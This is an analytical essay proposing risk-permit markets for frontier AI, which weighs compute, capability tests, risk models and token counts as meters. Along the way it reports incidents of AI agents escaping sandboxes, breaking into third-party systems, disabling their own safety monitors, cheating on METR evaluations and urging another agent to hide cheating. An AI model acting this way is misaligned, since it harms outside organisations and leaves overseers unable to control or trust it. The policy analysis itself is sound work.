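A model that only predicts text during pre-training has no obvious way to harm anyone. It could do harm once the developer connects it to tools that let it write and run programs and work through a task by itself, as an agent. Developers do this during reinforcement learning and testing, usually inside a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). An agent that got out could attack critical systems or copy itself to machines the developer doesn't control.

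In 2026, AI agents that were being trained or tested reached real systems several times. The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release did most of this, but agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset.

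OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They describe these AI readers as often unreliable, so their account of what the agents in the incident were trying to do deserves some caution.

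OpenAI had created the risk well before the harm occurred in testing, and at least part of that risk came from training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. An internal team noticed some of it in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. The main break-in started on 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July. OpenAI also found that one of the research model's training runs had reinforced its tendency to probe for ways around restrictions, which may have contributed to the breach.

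The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. The models were an internal research model, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not state whether it had released the latter two by the time of the tests.

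Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that by September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around its restrictions during a training run, before the model was finished. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but reached a public chatbot and sent it questions. The consequences were slight. However, OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, and it didn't. Someone had to stop it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused work on its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second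 time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

In another case, which OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, so nobody was harmed. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

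None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They show that risk arises during training and testing, but not how large it is. In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, one company's models broke into real systems when its tests had gone wrong, but nobody knows what share of such break-ins by more capable models would cause mass deaths.

Testing is risky partly because of how companies do it. Anthropic, for example, tests models without the safeguards it puts on released ones, to measure what the underlying model can do. Charging a fixed number of permits per test would discourage developers from finding out whether their models are dangerous, so a regulator would do better to charge for poor containment.

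### Theft and internal use

A model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. The hazard rate is the monthly chance of theft multiplied by the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. If both chances were one in a thousand, the hazard rate would be one in a million per month, as in the example above.

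The risk of theft begins as soon as training has produced weights worth stealing and lasts until the developer deletes every copy. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier models roughly as American regulators certify aircraft, gives theft as a reason to regulate from early development rather than from deployment. The regulator would check a developer's security before permitting a large training run. Under a permit market, a company that trained an alarming model and locked it away would still expose the public to the risk of theft.

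A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. OpenAI's training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet, but once a model enters internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure. A summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, says this access increases risk.

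At this stage, an employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, could turn the model to harmful ends, or the model could act against its instructions. OpenAI names both dangers in the safety document for its GPT-6.2 models, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In a mild case of the second, OpenAI told a model under internal evaluation to report its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the model got around the restrictions and posted them on a public site, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

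Few people have access to a model during internal deployment, which limits misuse. But those people often have the most capable model and the fewest restrictions, and outsiders may not know the model exists. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main obstacles to enforcing its scheme.

### Release and later changes

A hosted service lets strangers use the model. Someone might ask it for help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, or might lose control of the model after putting it in charge of a task. Each request has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, but these chances add up over many requests.

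*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 methods of monitoring models in use, verifying what they are and enforcing rules on them. For 15 of the methods, at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology. None was adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself. These are one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

A developer that hosts a model commits to its risk gradually, because it can switch the model off. In the example above, shutting the service down after four months would avoid the 96 millionths of risk from the other eight. A developer that published the weights couldn't avoid any of the risk. Even if the hazard rate stayed at 12 millionths a month, five years of use by other people would add up to 720 millionths, all of which the developer would have committed to on the day of publication. The rate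 would probably be higher than for a hosted service, because users can fine-tune away the safeguards built into the model, although Ansari notes that controls on other companies' platforms can still work after such fine-tuning.

Later changes can raise the risk at any stage. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's life into 32 stages according to who could attack it and how. It separates updates from the original distribution because updates are often installed automatically, without review, so an attacker could use a trusted channel to spread a harmful version.

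An update can also be dangerous without changing the model's weights. A modest model can become a capable agent if its developer gives it tools, long-term memory and software that keeps it working for days. A regulator that looked only at the weights would miss these updates, and also those that lower the risk, such as a better misuse filter.

### Whether wide use accounts for most of the risk

Someone could still argue that risk before release is too small to require permits. Even the largest AI companies have far fewer employees than a popular model has users, and some of those users want to do harm. A year of public use also involves far more activity than a few months of testing.

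Ansari's paper adds that a model's abilities depend less and less on training alone. Models do better when they reason for longer or try a problem many times, and tools extend what they can do. An ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one system might take only 10^24 in another that does more computing when it is used. A regulator that counted only training would record the second system as a hundred times smaller, even though it had the same ability.

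This is a good objection to measuring risk by training compute, but it doesn't show that the risk begins at release. Developers can use a model heavily long before then, giving it tools and letting it reason at length. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible for the July breach had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and the company had launched tens of thousands of agents for those tests.

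The argument that catastrophic risk arises mainly after release is strongest for misuse. Before release, only staff, intruders and thieves can misuse a model, because the public has no access to it. But an agent can act outside its limits without any customers, so when loss-of-control risk arises depends on how the rate of dangerous behaviour compares with the amount of use.

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. OpenAI reported that running the model with ChatGPT's software and instructions could cut that tendency more than 100-fold. This is the company's own figure, and it may not apply to other dangers because it covers only one kind of task.

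Taken at face value, it allows a rough comparison. Suppose an agent without those protections tries to break out in one run in 10,000, and a protected one in one run in a million. Then 20,000 test runs and 2 million customer runs would each produce two attempts on average. A popular service would probably pass 2 million runs quickly, so most attempts would come after release, which is consistent with the objection. But there would be an 86 percent chance of at least one attempt during testing. If a single attempt by a sufficiently capable model could be catastrophic, the catastrophe might happen before release. But if the developer caught the attempt and fixed the cause, testing would have made the release safer.

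Counts of real incidents can't settle where in a model's life the risk is incurred. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported losses of control, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, but that figure isn't broken down by stage. Incidents before release are also easy to miss. Anthropic found its first three only because it went back through old records, and OpenAI began publishing regular accounts of such behaviour only in September, with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

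Permits would also cover only the defined catastrophe. Public use of AI may cause a great deal of fraud, for instance, without requiring developers to surrender any permits. Evidence that most everyday harm comes from released models is therefore little help in determining where the catastrophic risk lies.

Release probably accounts for most of the misuse risk, at least if no one steals the weights first. It may account for most of the loss-of-control risk too. But the 2026 incidents show that things can go wrong earlier, and a market that required permits only at release would let developers take those earlier risks without needing permits for them.

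### How a trained model differs from fuel

A model that a company never sells can still do harm, as OpenAI's research model did, but a count of released models would leave it out. By contrast, a regulator can safely ignore unburned coal, because it adds almost nothing to global warming.

A tonne of coal burns only once, so a fuel supplier can surrender allowances in advance for the emissions its customers will cause. But one training run produces weights that a company can copy as often as it likes at almost no cost, so the amount of training doesn't determine the amount of later use. The tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July tests were copies of only a few models. Copies are likely to share the same faults, and hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI also found some that discovered what the others were doing and refused to take part.

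Finally, safeguards can greatly change how dangerous each copy of a model is, whereas the carbon in a tonne of coal is fixed. The scrubber in the earlier example removed 90 percent of a plant's sulphur dioxide. OpenAI achieved a 100-fold reduction, or 99 percent, on its test by changing what surrounded the model, without retraining it. The same weights could therefore require very different numbers of permits depending on how a company runs them.

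Such a reduction lasts only while the safeguards work. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened their monitoring systems during internal coding work in October 2026. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor in some cases at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. A developer that surrendered fewer permits because of a safeguard would owe more if the safeguard stopped working, even if the developer had changed nothing.

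## What can be metered, and how a measurement becomes a number of permits

Most power companies in Europe's emissions trading system calculate their carbon dioxide emissions instead of measuring them. They multiply an activity measure, the tonnes of fuel they burned, by an emission factor, the tonnes of carbon dioxide each tonne of fuel releases. The factor follows from the fuel's carbon content. A carbon atom has an atomic weight of 12 and the carbon dioxide molecule it forms weighs 44, so a tonne of carbon that burns completely produces 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of carbon dioxide. Coal that is two-thirds carbon therefore has a factor of about 2.44, and a plant that burns 10,000 tonnes of it must surrender about 24,400 allowances.

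A plant can instead put instruments in its chimney that continuously measure the concentration of a gas and the rate of flow. The American sulphur dioxide market relied on this method for coal-fired plants. The instruments cost more than a calculation, but they detect the reduction in gas from a scrubber, which a calculation from the fuel alone would miss.

A regulator could work out risk permits in the same way as fuel emissions:

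permits owed = activity measure × risk factor

If a regulator assigned 25 millionths of risk to every 10^26 training operations, and each permit covered one millionth, a run of 4 × 10^26 operations would require 100 permits. A laboratory can check a carbon factor by analysing a sample of the coal, but there is no equivalent sample to confirm the figure of 25 millionths.

Experience can't confirm it either. To be 95 percent confident that a certain kind of training run carried no more than 50 millionths of risk, a regulator would need to observe about 60,000 such runs without a catastrophe. Nobody will ever train that many frontier models of one kind, and the methods would change long before then. For the same reason, AI has no direct equivalent of the instruments in the chimney, which can measure sulphur dioxide continuously, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't.

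Some industries regulate risk per unit of activity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators use deaths per plant-year. But engineers can test aircraft parts separately and draw on decades of flight records, while AI developers have no comparable tests or records for catastrophes.

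An AI regulator would therefore have to choose something it can count and then decide how much risk to attach to it. The main candidates are these:

| Meter | What the regulator counts | Who holds the record | How an outsider could check it | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | Developer and data-centre operator | Compare it with the chips' usage records | Care and safeguards |
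| Capability tests | Scores on set tasks | Developer or outside evaluator | Repeat the tests | Who will use the ability, and how |
| Risk model | Estimated probability | Whoever makes the estimate | Examine the assumptions or make a second estimate | Routes to disaster that nobody thought of |
| Use | Text processed or months of service | Company running the model | Audit its bills and server logs | The difference between harmless and dangerous use |

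### Training operations

Training compute is the easiest of these to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 20,000 chips would need about six months to perform 10^26 operations. Developers estimate the total before training because they have to budget for the chips. A data-centre operator can check that total without seeing the model's design or its training data.

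Heim and Koessler defend compute partly on these practical grounds. They add that a developer can't easily cut its training compute without making the model less capable, although some ways of staying under a compute threshold sacrifice less capability. Larger training runs also cost more. Using an optimistic rental price, they estimate that the computing for a 10^26-operation run costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25, so a rule based on compute can avoid burdening small companies and academics.

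Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They call it a "very crude proxy for risk" because it rests on three imperfect correlations: more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. They argue that a cruder measure should trigger lighter duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that costlier duties should mostly depend on better measures. Charging developers permits for every computing operation would go against this advice, because it would base a costly duty on compute alone.

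Filtering is also easier than metering, because a filter only has to catch the dangerous models, while a meter has to measure how risky models are relative to one another. With a constant risk factor, ten training runs of 10^25 operations require as many permits as one run of 10^26. Counting this way is correct for coal, since ten small fires release as much carbon dioxide as one large fire that burns the same total amount. But if only the largest model can plan a devastating cyberattack, ten smaller ones together don't pose the same risk.

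The risk factor would also vary with the kind of data. The revoked American executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. If both thresholds marked the same level of danger, the factor for an operation on biological data would need to be a thousand times as high. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit biological models, because the relationship between compute and what a model can do is less well established in biology.

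Training methods improve too. According to Ansari, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability on the most demanding benchmarks falls by a factor of about three each year. If the permit factor stayed fixed and a model required 90 permits this year, an equally able model would require 30 if trained next year and 10 the year after. A regulator would have to triple the factor every year to keep the requirement at 90. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because society may also get better at defending itself against models of a given ability.

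Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can add as much ability as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20. Yet fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent as many operations as pre-training. If permits were based on the number of operations and pre-training required 100, fine-tuning would add only one, even though it might have made the model far more dangerous. Heim and Koessler would leave this compute out of the count to avoid measuring it again for every version, while the EU's AI Act suggests including it. Leaving it out is harder to justify when a training run includes large reinforcement-learning stages.

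The most radical objection comes from the researcher Sara Hooker. By Ansari's account, she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not consistently rise with compute. If she is right, no schedule of factors could make compute work as a meter. Heim and Koessler think she underrates compute as a filter, but she could still be right about its use as a meter.

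### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly. The developer or an outside evaluator gives the model tasks and records how many it completes, and a regulator with access to the model can repeat the tests. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of test results highly unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a task can also change the result. A failure is particularly hard to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools, or might have failed deliberately.

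The evaluator METR ran into a different problem in June 2026. It summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The longer tasks were supposed to help it measure newer models.

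OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of the tasks, according to METR (2026). In some cases, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how the task would be marked. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave a time horizon of more than 270 hours.

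METR also tried discarding the attempts in which Sol had cheated. According to R&D World, this produced an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but METR said it did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding these attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

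If a regulator had required one permit per hour of time horizon, Sol's developer would have owed 11, 71 or more than 270 permits for the same model and the same tests, depending on how cheating was scored. METR's usual rule would have given the lowest number. That rule is sensible for measuring honest work, but using it to set the number of permits would reward a developer whose model cheats, even though a tendency to break rules is one of the things that could make a capable model dangerous.

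A regulator could reduce the problem by using broad bands. If every model with a time horizon above eight hours required the same number of permits, Sol would fall in the same band on all three estimates. But its main rivals would fall in that band too. According to Transformer, Sol roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and trailed Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. A band wide enough to cover all three estimates for Sol would therefore treat the leading models as equally risky.

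Even a perfect test of ability would leave out much of what determines risk. Koessler and colleagues mention how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. METR's tasks measure success at software work, which is useful to honest programmers as well as to attackers. A test of the bare model would also give the same score if the developer later added a misuse filter, which is the same problem as charging for the sulphur in coal. To reward the filter, an evaluator would have to test the model with its safeguards in place and measure how often people could get past them.

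### Estimating the probability itself

A regulator could avoid these proxies by requiring an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Each permit would cover a one-in-a-million chance, so a run with an estimated risk of 50 in a million would need 50 permits. Analysts would build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to a catastrophe and assigns each a probability. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues describe dividing the problem into five steps, from the idea to the release of the weapon, and asking separate assessors about each.

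Errors multiply along such a chain. Suppose the estimate for each of the five steps could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 2^5, or 32, so if the estimate is 50 permits, the correct number could be as low as about 1.6 or as high as 1,600. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the typical error would still be nearly fivefold.

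Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to expect large errors. There is little data from past incidents, so analysts have to rely on models and expert judgement. Nobody has a good understanding of how AI systems work or why they fail. Information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and weak points in society's defences.

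If three equally credible experts estimate the risk at 5, 50 and 500 millionths, the regulator should require 185 permits, the average of their estimates, because that is the overall probability given the uncertainty about which expert is right. Requiring 50, the middle estimate, would allow too much risk on average. But the average depends mostly on the highest estimate, so developers would have good reason to dispute the choice of experts. Doubling the highest estimate to 1,000 would raise the requirement to about 352 permits, whereas doubling the lowest would add fewer than two.

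Developers would also have reason to produce low estimates of their own. Koessler and colleagues raise this concern about risk thresholds, under which a company may go ahead only if its estimated risk is below a limit. A company well below the limit gains nothing by lowering its estimate further, but in a permit market it would always gain, because every millionth of risk has a price. If a permit cost $100,000, persuading the regulator to accept 40 permits instead of 50 would save $1 million.

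Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' risk estimates or require outside assessors. They still conclude that the estimates should inform decisions without determining them, at least until they become more reliable. This is a serious objection to risk permits in general, because a permit market has to use some risk estimate to set the number of permits a developer owes. Measuring compute or test scores instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the risk factor that converts them into permits still depends on an estimate of risk.

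*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, November 2026), a theoretical proposal, is the closest AI equivalent to the instruments that measure emissions in a chimney. It proposes software that monitors a system in use, predicts what it will do next and treats unexpected behaviour as evidence that the risk has changed. Banerjee and Raju argue that risk isn't a fixed property of a model, since it also depends on the data, hardware and setting. Continuous estimates could in principle detect a failing safeguard, as chimney instruments would detect a broken scrubber.

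But the software would only infer risk from behaviour, so somebody would still have to decide how many millionths of risk to assign to a given surprise. Banerjee and Raju also define risk as expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity. By that definition, a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people equals the certain death of ten. A risk permit covers only the chance of catastrophe, so a regulator would have to separate catastrophes from other harms before using their measure.

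### Tokens and months of service

Counting use makes sense for risks that build up while a model runs. A regulator could count months of service or tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Hosted services have few providers and already keep records, so they avoid the monitoring cost that rules out charging individual drivers for petrol. EU law already uses a similar measure. Heim and Koessler note that under the Digital Services Act, an online platform takes on extra duties once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

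Ansari assessed how ready such records are for regulators to use, comparing 20 methods from a list of 27 with documentation that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published by May 2026. The 15 methods already in production received the top rating. Of the other five, two need perhaps two or three years of further work, two need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

Token counting is one of the fifteen. All four providers already report token counts with each response for billing, and they count a model's hidden reasoning separately. Metering the electricity each request uses is the speculative one, since no provider offers it.

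A method with the top rating may still produce numbers that a regulator can't trust. Ansari separately judged each method against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the developer, the company running the model, its users and anyone who fine-tunes it. Thirteen of the 20 methods were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with a state's resources. Token counting was adequate against three of the twelve kinds of adversary, partly adequate against one, inadequate against two and irrelevant to the other six.

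A permit market must guard most against cheating by the company running the model, because that company would both keep the count and owe the permits. The tools that could prove to an outsider that a company's records are accurate are the least developed. Running models on hardware that certifies what it has done needs a few more years, and mathematical proofs of each computation still need research.

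These ratings also have limits. Ansari searched the providers' documents by keyword without reading them in full, and covered only commercial services, not models that people run on their own machines. A second rater checked only some of the readiness ratings, and nobody checked Ansari's judgements about adversaries. Agreement between the two raters was 0.74 on Ansari's preferred measure, where 1 is perfect, but 0.53 on a stricter version.

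An auditor could catch some false reports without new technology by comparing declared usage with revenue. If a company sold a trillion tokens but declared only half of them, its revenue would look too high. Internal use brings in no revenue, so an auditor would need the data centre's records, and a company that owns its data centre keeps those records itself. When people run open-weight models on their own computers, nobody has a complete record of the usage.

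Even if tokens are counted accurately, basing permits on the count ignores what the tokens are used for. A billion tokens of homework help would require far more permits than a few thousand explaining how to attack a water supply. Counting tokens could also penalise developers for safety checks. If a developer has a second model read every answer and block dangerous ones, the service processes more tokens and the developer owes more permits, unless the regulator exempts the checks. Requiring a fixed number of permits per month avoids this, but a developer would owe as many for a service with a hundred customers as for one with a hundred million.

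### What an average factor does

Suppose two developers each carry out a training run with the same amount of compute. The careful developer's run has a true risk of 5 permits, and the other's has a true risk of 50. A regulator that can measure only compute would charge each developer the average, 27.5 permits. The total is 55, which is correct, so the cap holds. But the careful developer pays for 22.5 permits too many, and the other pays for 22.5 too few.

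With a fixed average factor, neither developer gains by being safer. Suppose the riskier one could cut its risk from 50 permits' worth to 10 by spending $1 million on better containment, and permits cost $100,000 each. If the regulator could measure the improvement, the developer would need 40 fewer permits and save $4 million. With the fixed factor it would save nothing, so it has no financial reason to spend the $1 million.

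Recalculating the average every year would help a little. After the improvement, the average would fall to 7.5 permits, saving each developer 20 permits, including the one that had done nothing new. If the average covered ten runs of equal size, the developer that paid for the containment would save only a tenth of its reduction, or 4 permits. Those are worth $400,000, less than half of what it spent.

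An average is also accurate only for the mix of developers used to calculate it. If the careful developer keeps to one run while the other expands to three, together they surrender 4 × 27.5 = 110 permits for a true risk of 155. The cap then allows 45 permits' worth of risk that no permit covers. An average carbon factor for electricity retailers creates a similar problem, but there the regulator can measure each power plant's emissions and correct the average.

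Random errors in a test weaken the incentive to be careful but don't remove it. Suppose a test correctly distinguishes careful runs from risky ones four times out of five, and a developer owes 5 permits if its run passes and 50 if it fails. A careful developer then owes 14 permits on average (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50), and a riskier one owes 41. Together they owe an average of 55, the same as with a perfect test. Being careful saves 27 permits, which is 60 percent of the 45 it would save if the test made no errors.

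Errors that a developer can influence are worse. If the riskier developer learns to pass the test half the time, it surrenders only 27.5 permits on average and the total falls to 41.5, although the true risk is still 55. The developer's effort has gone into passing the test, and the cap no longer limits the true risk. A meter's resistance to manipulation therefore matters more than its precision, which is the strongest argument for keeping compute in the formula even though it is a crude measure.

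Koessler and colleagues propose using risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mostly on those thresholds. A permit regulator could adapt this by having an independent panel set a risk factor for each class of model, outside evaluators decide which class a model belongs to, and the developer report only its activity.

The developer would then control only the part that is easiest to audit. But a mistake by the panel would affect every model in the class. If all the factors were half what they should be, a cap of 1,000 permits would allow 2,000 millionths of risk. The panel could guard against this by starting every model at a high factor and lowering it only when test results justified it, which would also give careful developers a reason to submit to testing.

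## Permits surrendered for a training run

A regulator could demand permits as early as the training run, when the developer can still decide not to build the model. The permits could cover only the risk of the run itself, such as an agent breaking out of a test, or also the risk from everything the finished model might later do. In the earlier example of a model with a lifetime risk of 250 millionths, training accounted for 40. The developer would owe 40 permits under the first rule and 250 under the second.

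### From declaration to reconciliation

A developer would first declare the run it plans. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what companies could disclose at this point, including the expected dates and number of operations, a description of the training data, the abilities the model will probably have, and how the company will watch for danger during training.

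The regulator would then calculate how many permits the developer owes. At the invented factor used earlier, 25 millionths per 10^26 operations, a run of 4 × 10^26 operations would require 100 permits. The developer would buy any it lacks and surrender all 100. The regulator would then cancel them, and training could start.

After the run, an auditor compares the plan with what happened. If the run used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the developer owes another 15 permits. If it used 3.6 × 10^26, the regulator gives 10 back. Developers should have to surrender any extra permits before they exceed the declared total, and pay a fine if they don't. With both the refund and the fine, a developer does best by declaring slightly more than it expects to use.

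An auditor can check the developer's count against the data centre's bills. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that cloud companies charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The bills give only an upper limit, because chips rarely work at full speed. If the 20,000 chips in Heim and Koessler's example averaged 40 percent of full speed, they would perform 4 × 10^25 operations in six months instead of 10^26. The bill would be the same, so the auditor would also need the chips' performance logs.

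A developer might also train a model without declaring it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the largest data centres should give auditors anonymised usage reports. It also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

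### When the permits are due

Requiring permits before the run starts keeps developers from lawfully taking risks they have no permits for, but it ties up their money earlier. At an assumed $100,000 each, 100 permits cost $10 million, and buying them six months early costs about $400,000 in interest at 8 percent a year. That is small compared with the computing for this run, which would cost about $280 million at the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used.

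A later surrender date would give the regulator better information. It could demand permits when the run passes 10^26 operations, for example, and by then evaluators could test the partly trained model. But the developer would already have spent about $70 million on computing. If permits had become scarce, it would probably lobby for more before giving up the run.

A threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Suppose a developer must surrender permits for the whole run once it exceeds 10^26 operations. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations then requires 27.5 permits, while a run of 0.99 × 10^26 requires none. The regulator could remove this jump by requiring permits only for operations above the threshold, but developers could then avoid surrendering any by splitting a large run into several small ones.

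Waiting until the run is complete would give the most accurate count of permits owed and make refunds unnecessary. But by then the developer has taken all the risk of training, and if it has no permits, the regulator can only punish it.

It can also be hard to tell when training is complete. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its release in September 2026. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. A developer that owed permits only once training was complete could claim that a model like this was still in training.

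The best time to surrender permits is therefore at the start of each training stage, not only at the start of the whole run. A developer could surrender some permits before pre-training and more before reinforcement learning. The regulator could base the second number on what evaluators learned from the pre-trained model.

### Reinforcement learning and abandoned runs

Requiring permits for each stage also lets the regulator set a different risk factor for each. Suppose a run uses 3 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 1 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. At a uniform factor of 25 millionths per 10^26 operations, the stages require 75 and 25 permits. The regulator might set a higher factor for reinforcement learning because the model then acts, often with tools, rather than only predicting text as it does in pre-training. With factors of 5 for pre-training and 85 for reinforcement learning,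 the stages would require 15 and 85 permits, and the total would still be 100.

These factors are invented, but there are reasons to think the later stage is more dangerous per operation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes an unreleased model that passed unauthorised instructions to an agent during training, telling it to ignore OpenAI's instructions and hide that it had cheated on a task.

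The difference matters most when a developer abandons a run. If the developer in the example had surrendered all 100 permits in advance and stopped after pre-training, it would get back 25 permits under the uniform factor and 85 under the separate factors. Without a refund, it would save no permits by stopping a run that had begun to look dangerous. A full refund would mean that it had taken the risk of pre-training without using any permits.

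A developer that stops halfway through reinforcement learning should get a refund only for the operations it didn't perform. Even that refund may be too large if the developer stopped because an agent escaped, since the run was then riskier than the regulator had assumed. The regulator could withhold the refund after a serious breach of containment, but this might encourage companies to hide breaches. It would do better to give the refund to companies that report a breach promptly and fine those that conceal one.

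Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October. A company that paused like this wouldn't owe permits for operations it hadn't performed, and it could use the permits it had already surrendered when training resumed.

If a developer discards the result of reinforcement learning and starts again from the same base model, as OpenAI hopes to do, it should owe permits only for the new stage. In the example, each new attempt would require 85 permits at the separate factors but only 25 at the uniform factor, which is far too few.

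As with tokens, the regulator would have to leave safety checks out of the count. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the monitored inference computing. If the company monitored all 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning in the example, counting the monitoring would require 17 more permits, and the company could save $1.7 million by switching the monitors off.

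### Christoph's risk-weighted compute permits

Christoph proposed a market of this kind in February 2026, in an article for the World Economic Forum. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of what a model can do. It would then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period, and developers would need permits denominated in units of compute.

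The number of permits would also depend on a risk multiplier, which the regulator would base on independent evaluations:

permits owed = compute used in the run × risk multiplier

Developers with stronger safeguards and less risk of misuse would get a lower multiplier and need fewer permits for the same run. The multiplier is meant to reward care, which a permit requirement based on compute alone can't do.

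The multiplier also changes how much training the cap allows. Suppose the regulator issues 20 permits, each covering 10^26 operations at a multiplier of 1. Two developers each plan a run of 8 × 10^26 operations. The more careful developer has a multiplier of 0.75 and owes 6 permits, while the other has a multiplier of 1.5 and owes 12. If evaluators gave every developer a multiplier of 0.5, the 20 permits would cover 40 × 10^26 operations, twice as many as at a multiplier of 1. That is appropriate if the training is half as risky, but lenient evaluators would loosen the cap without a vote to raise it.

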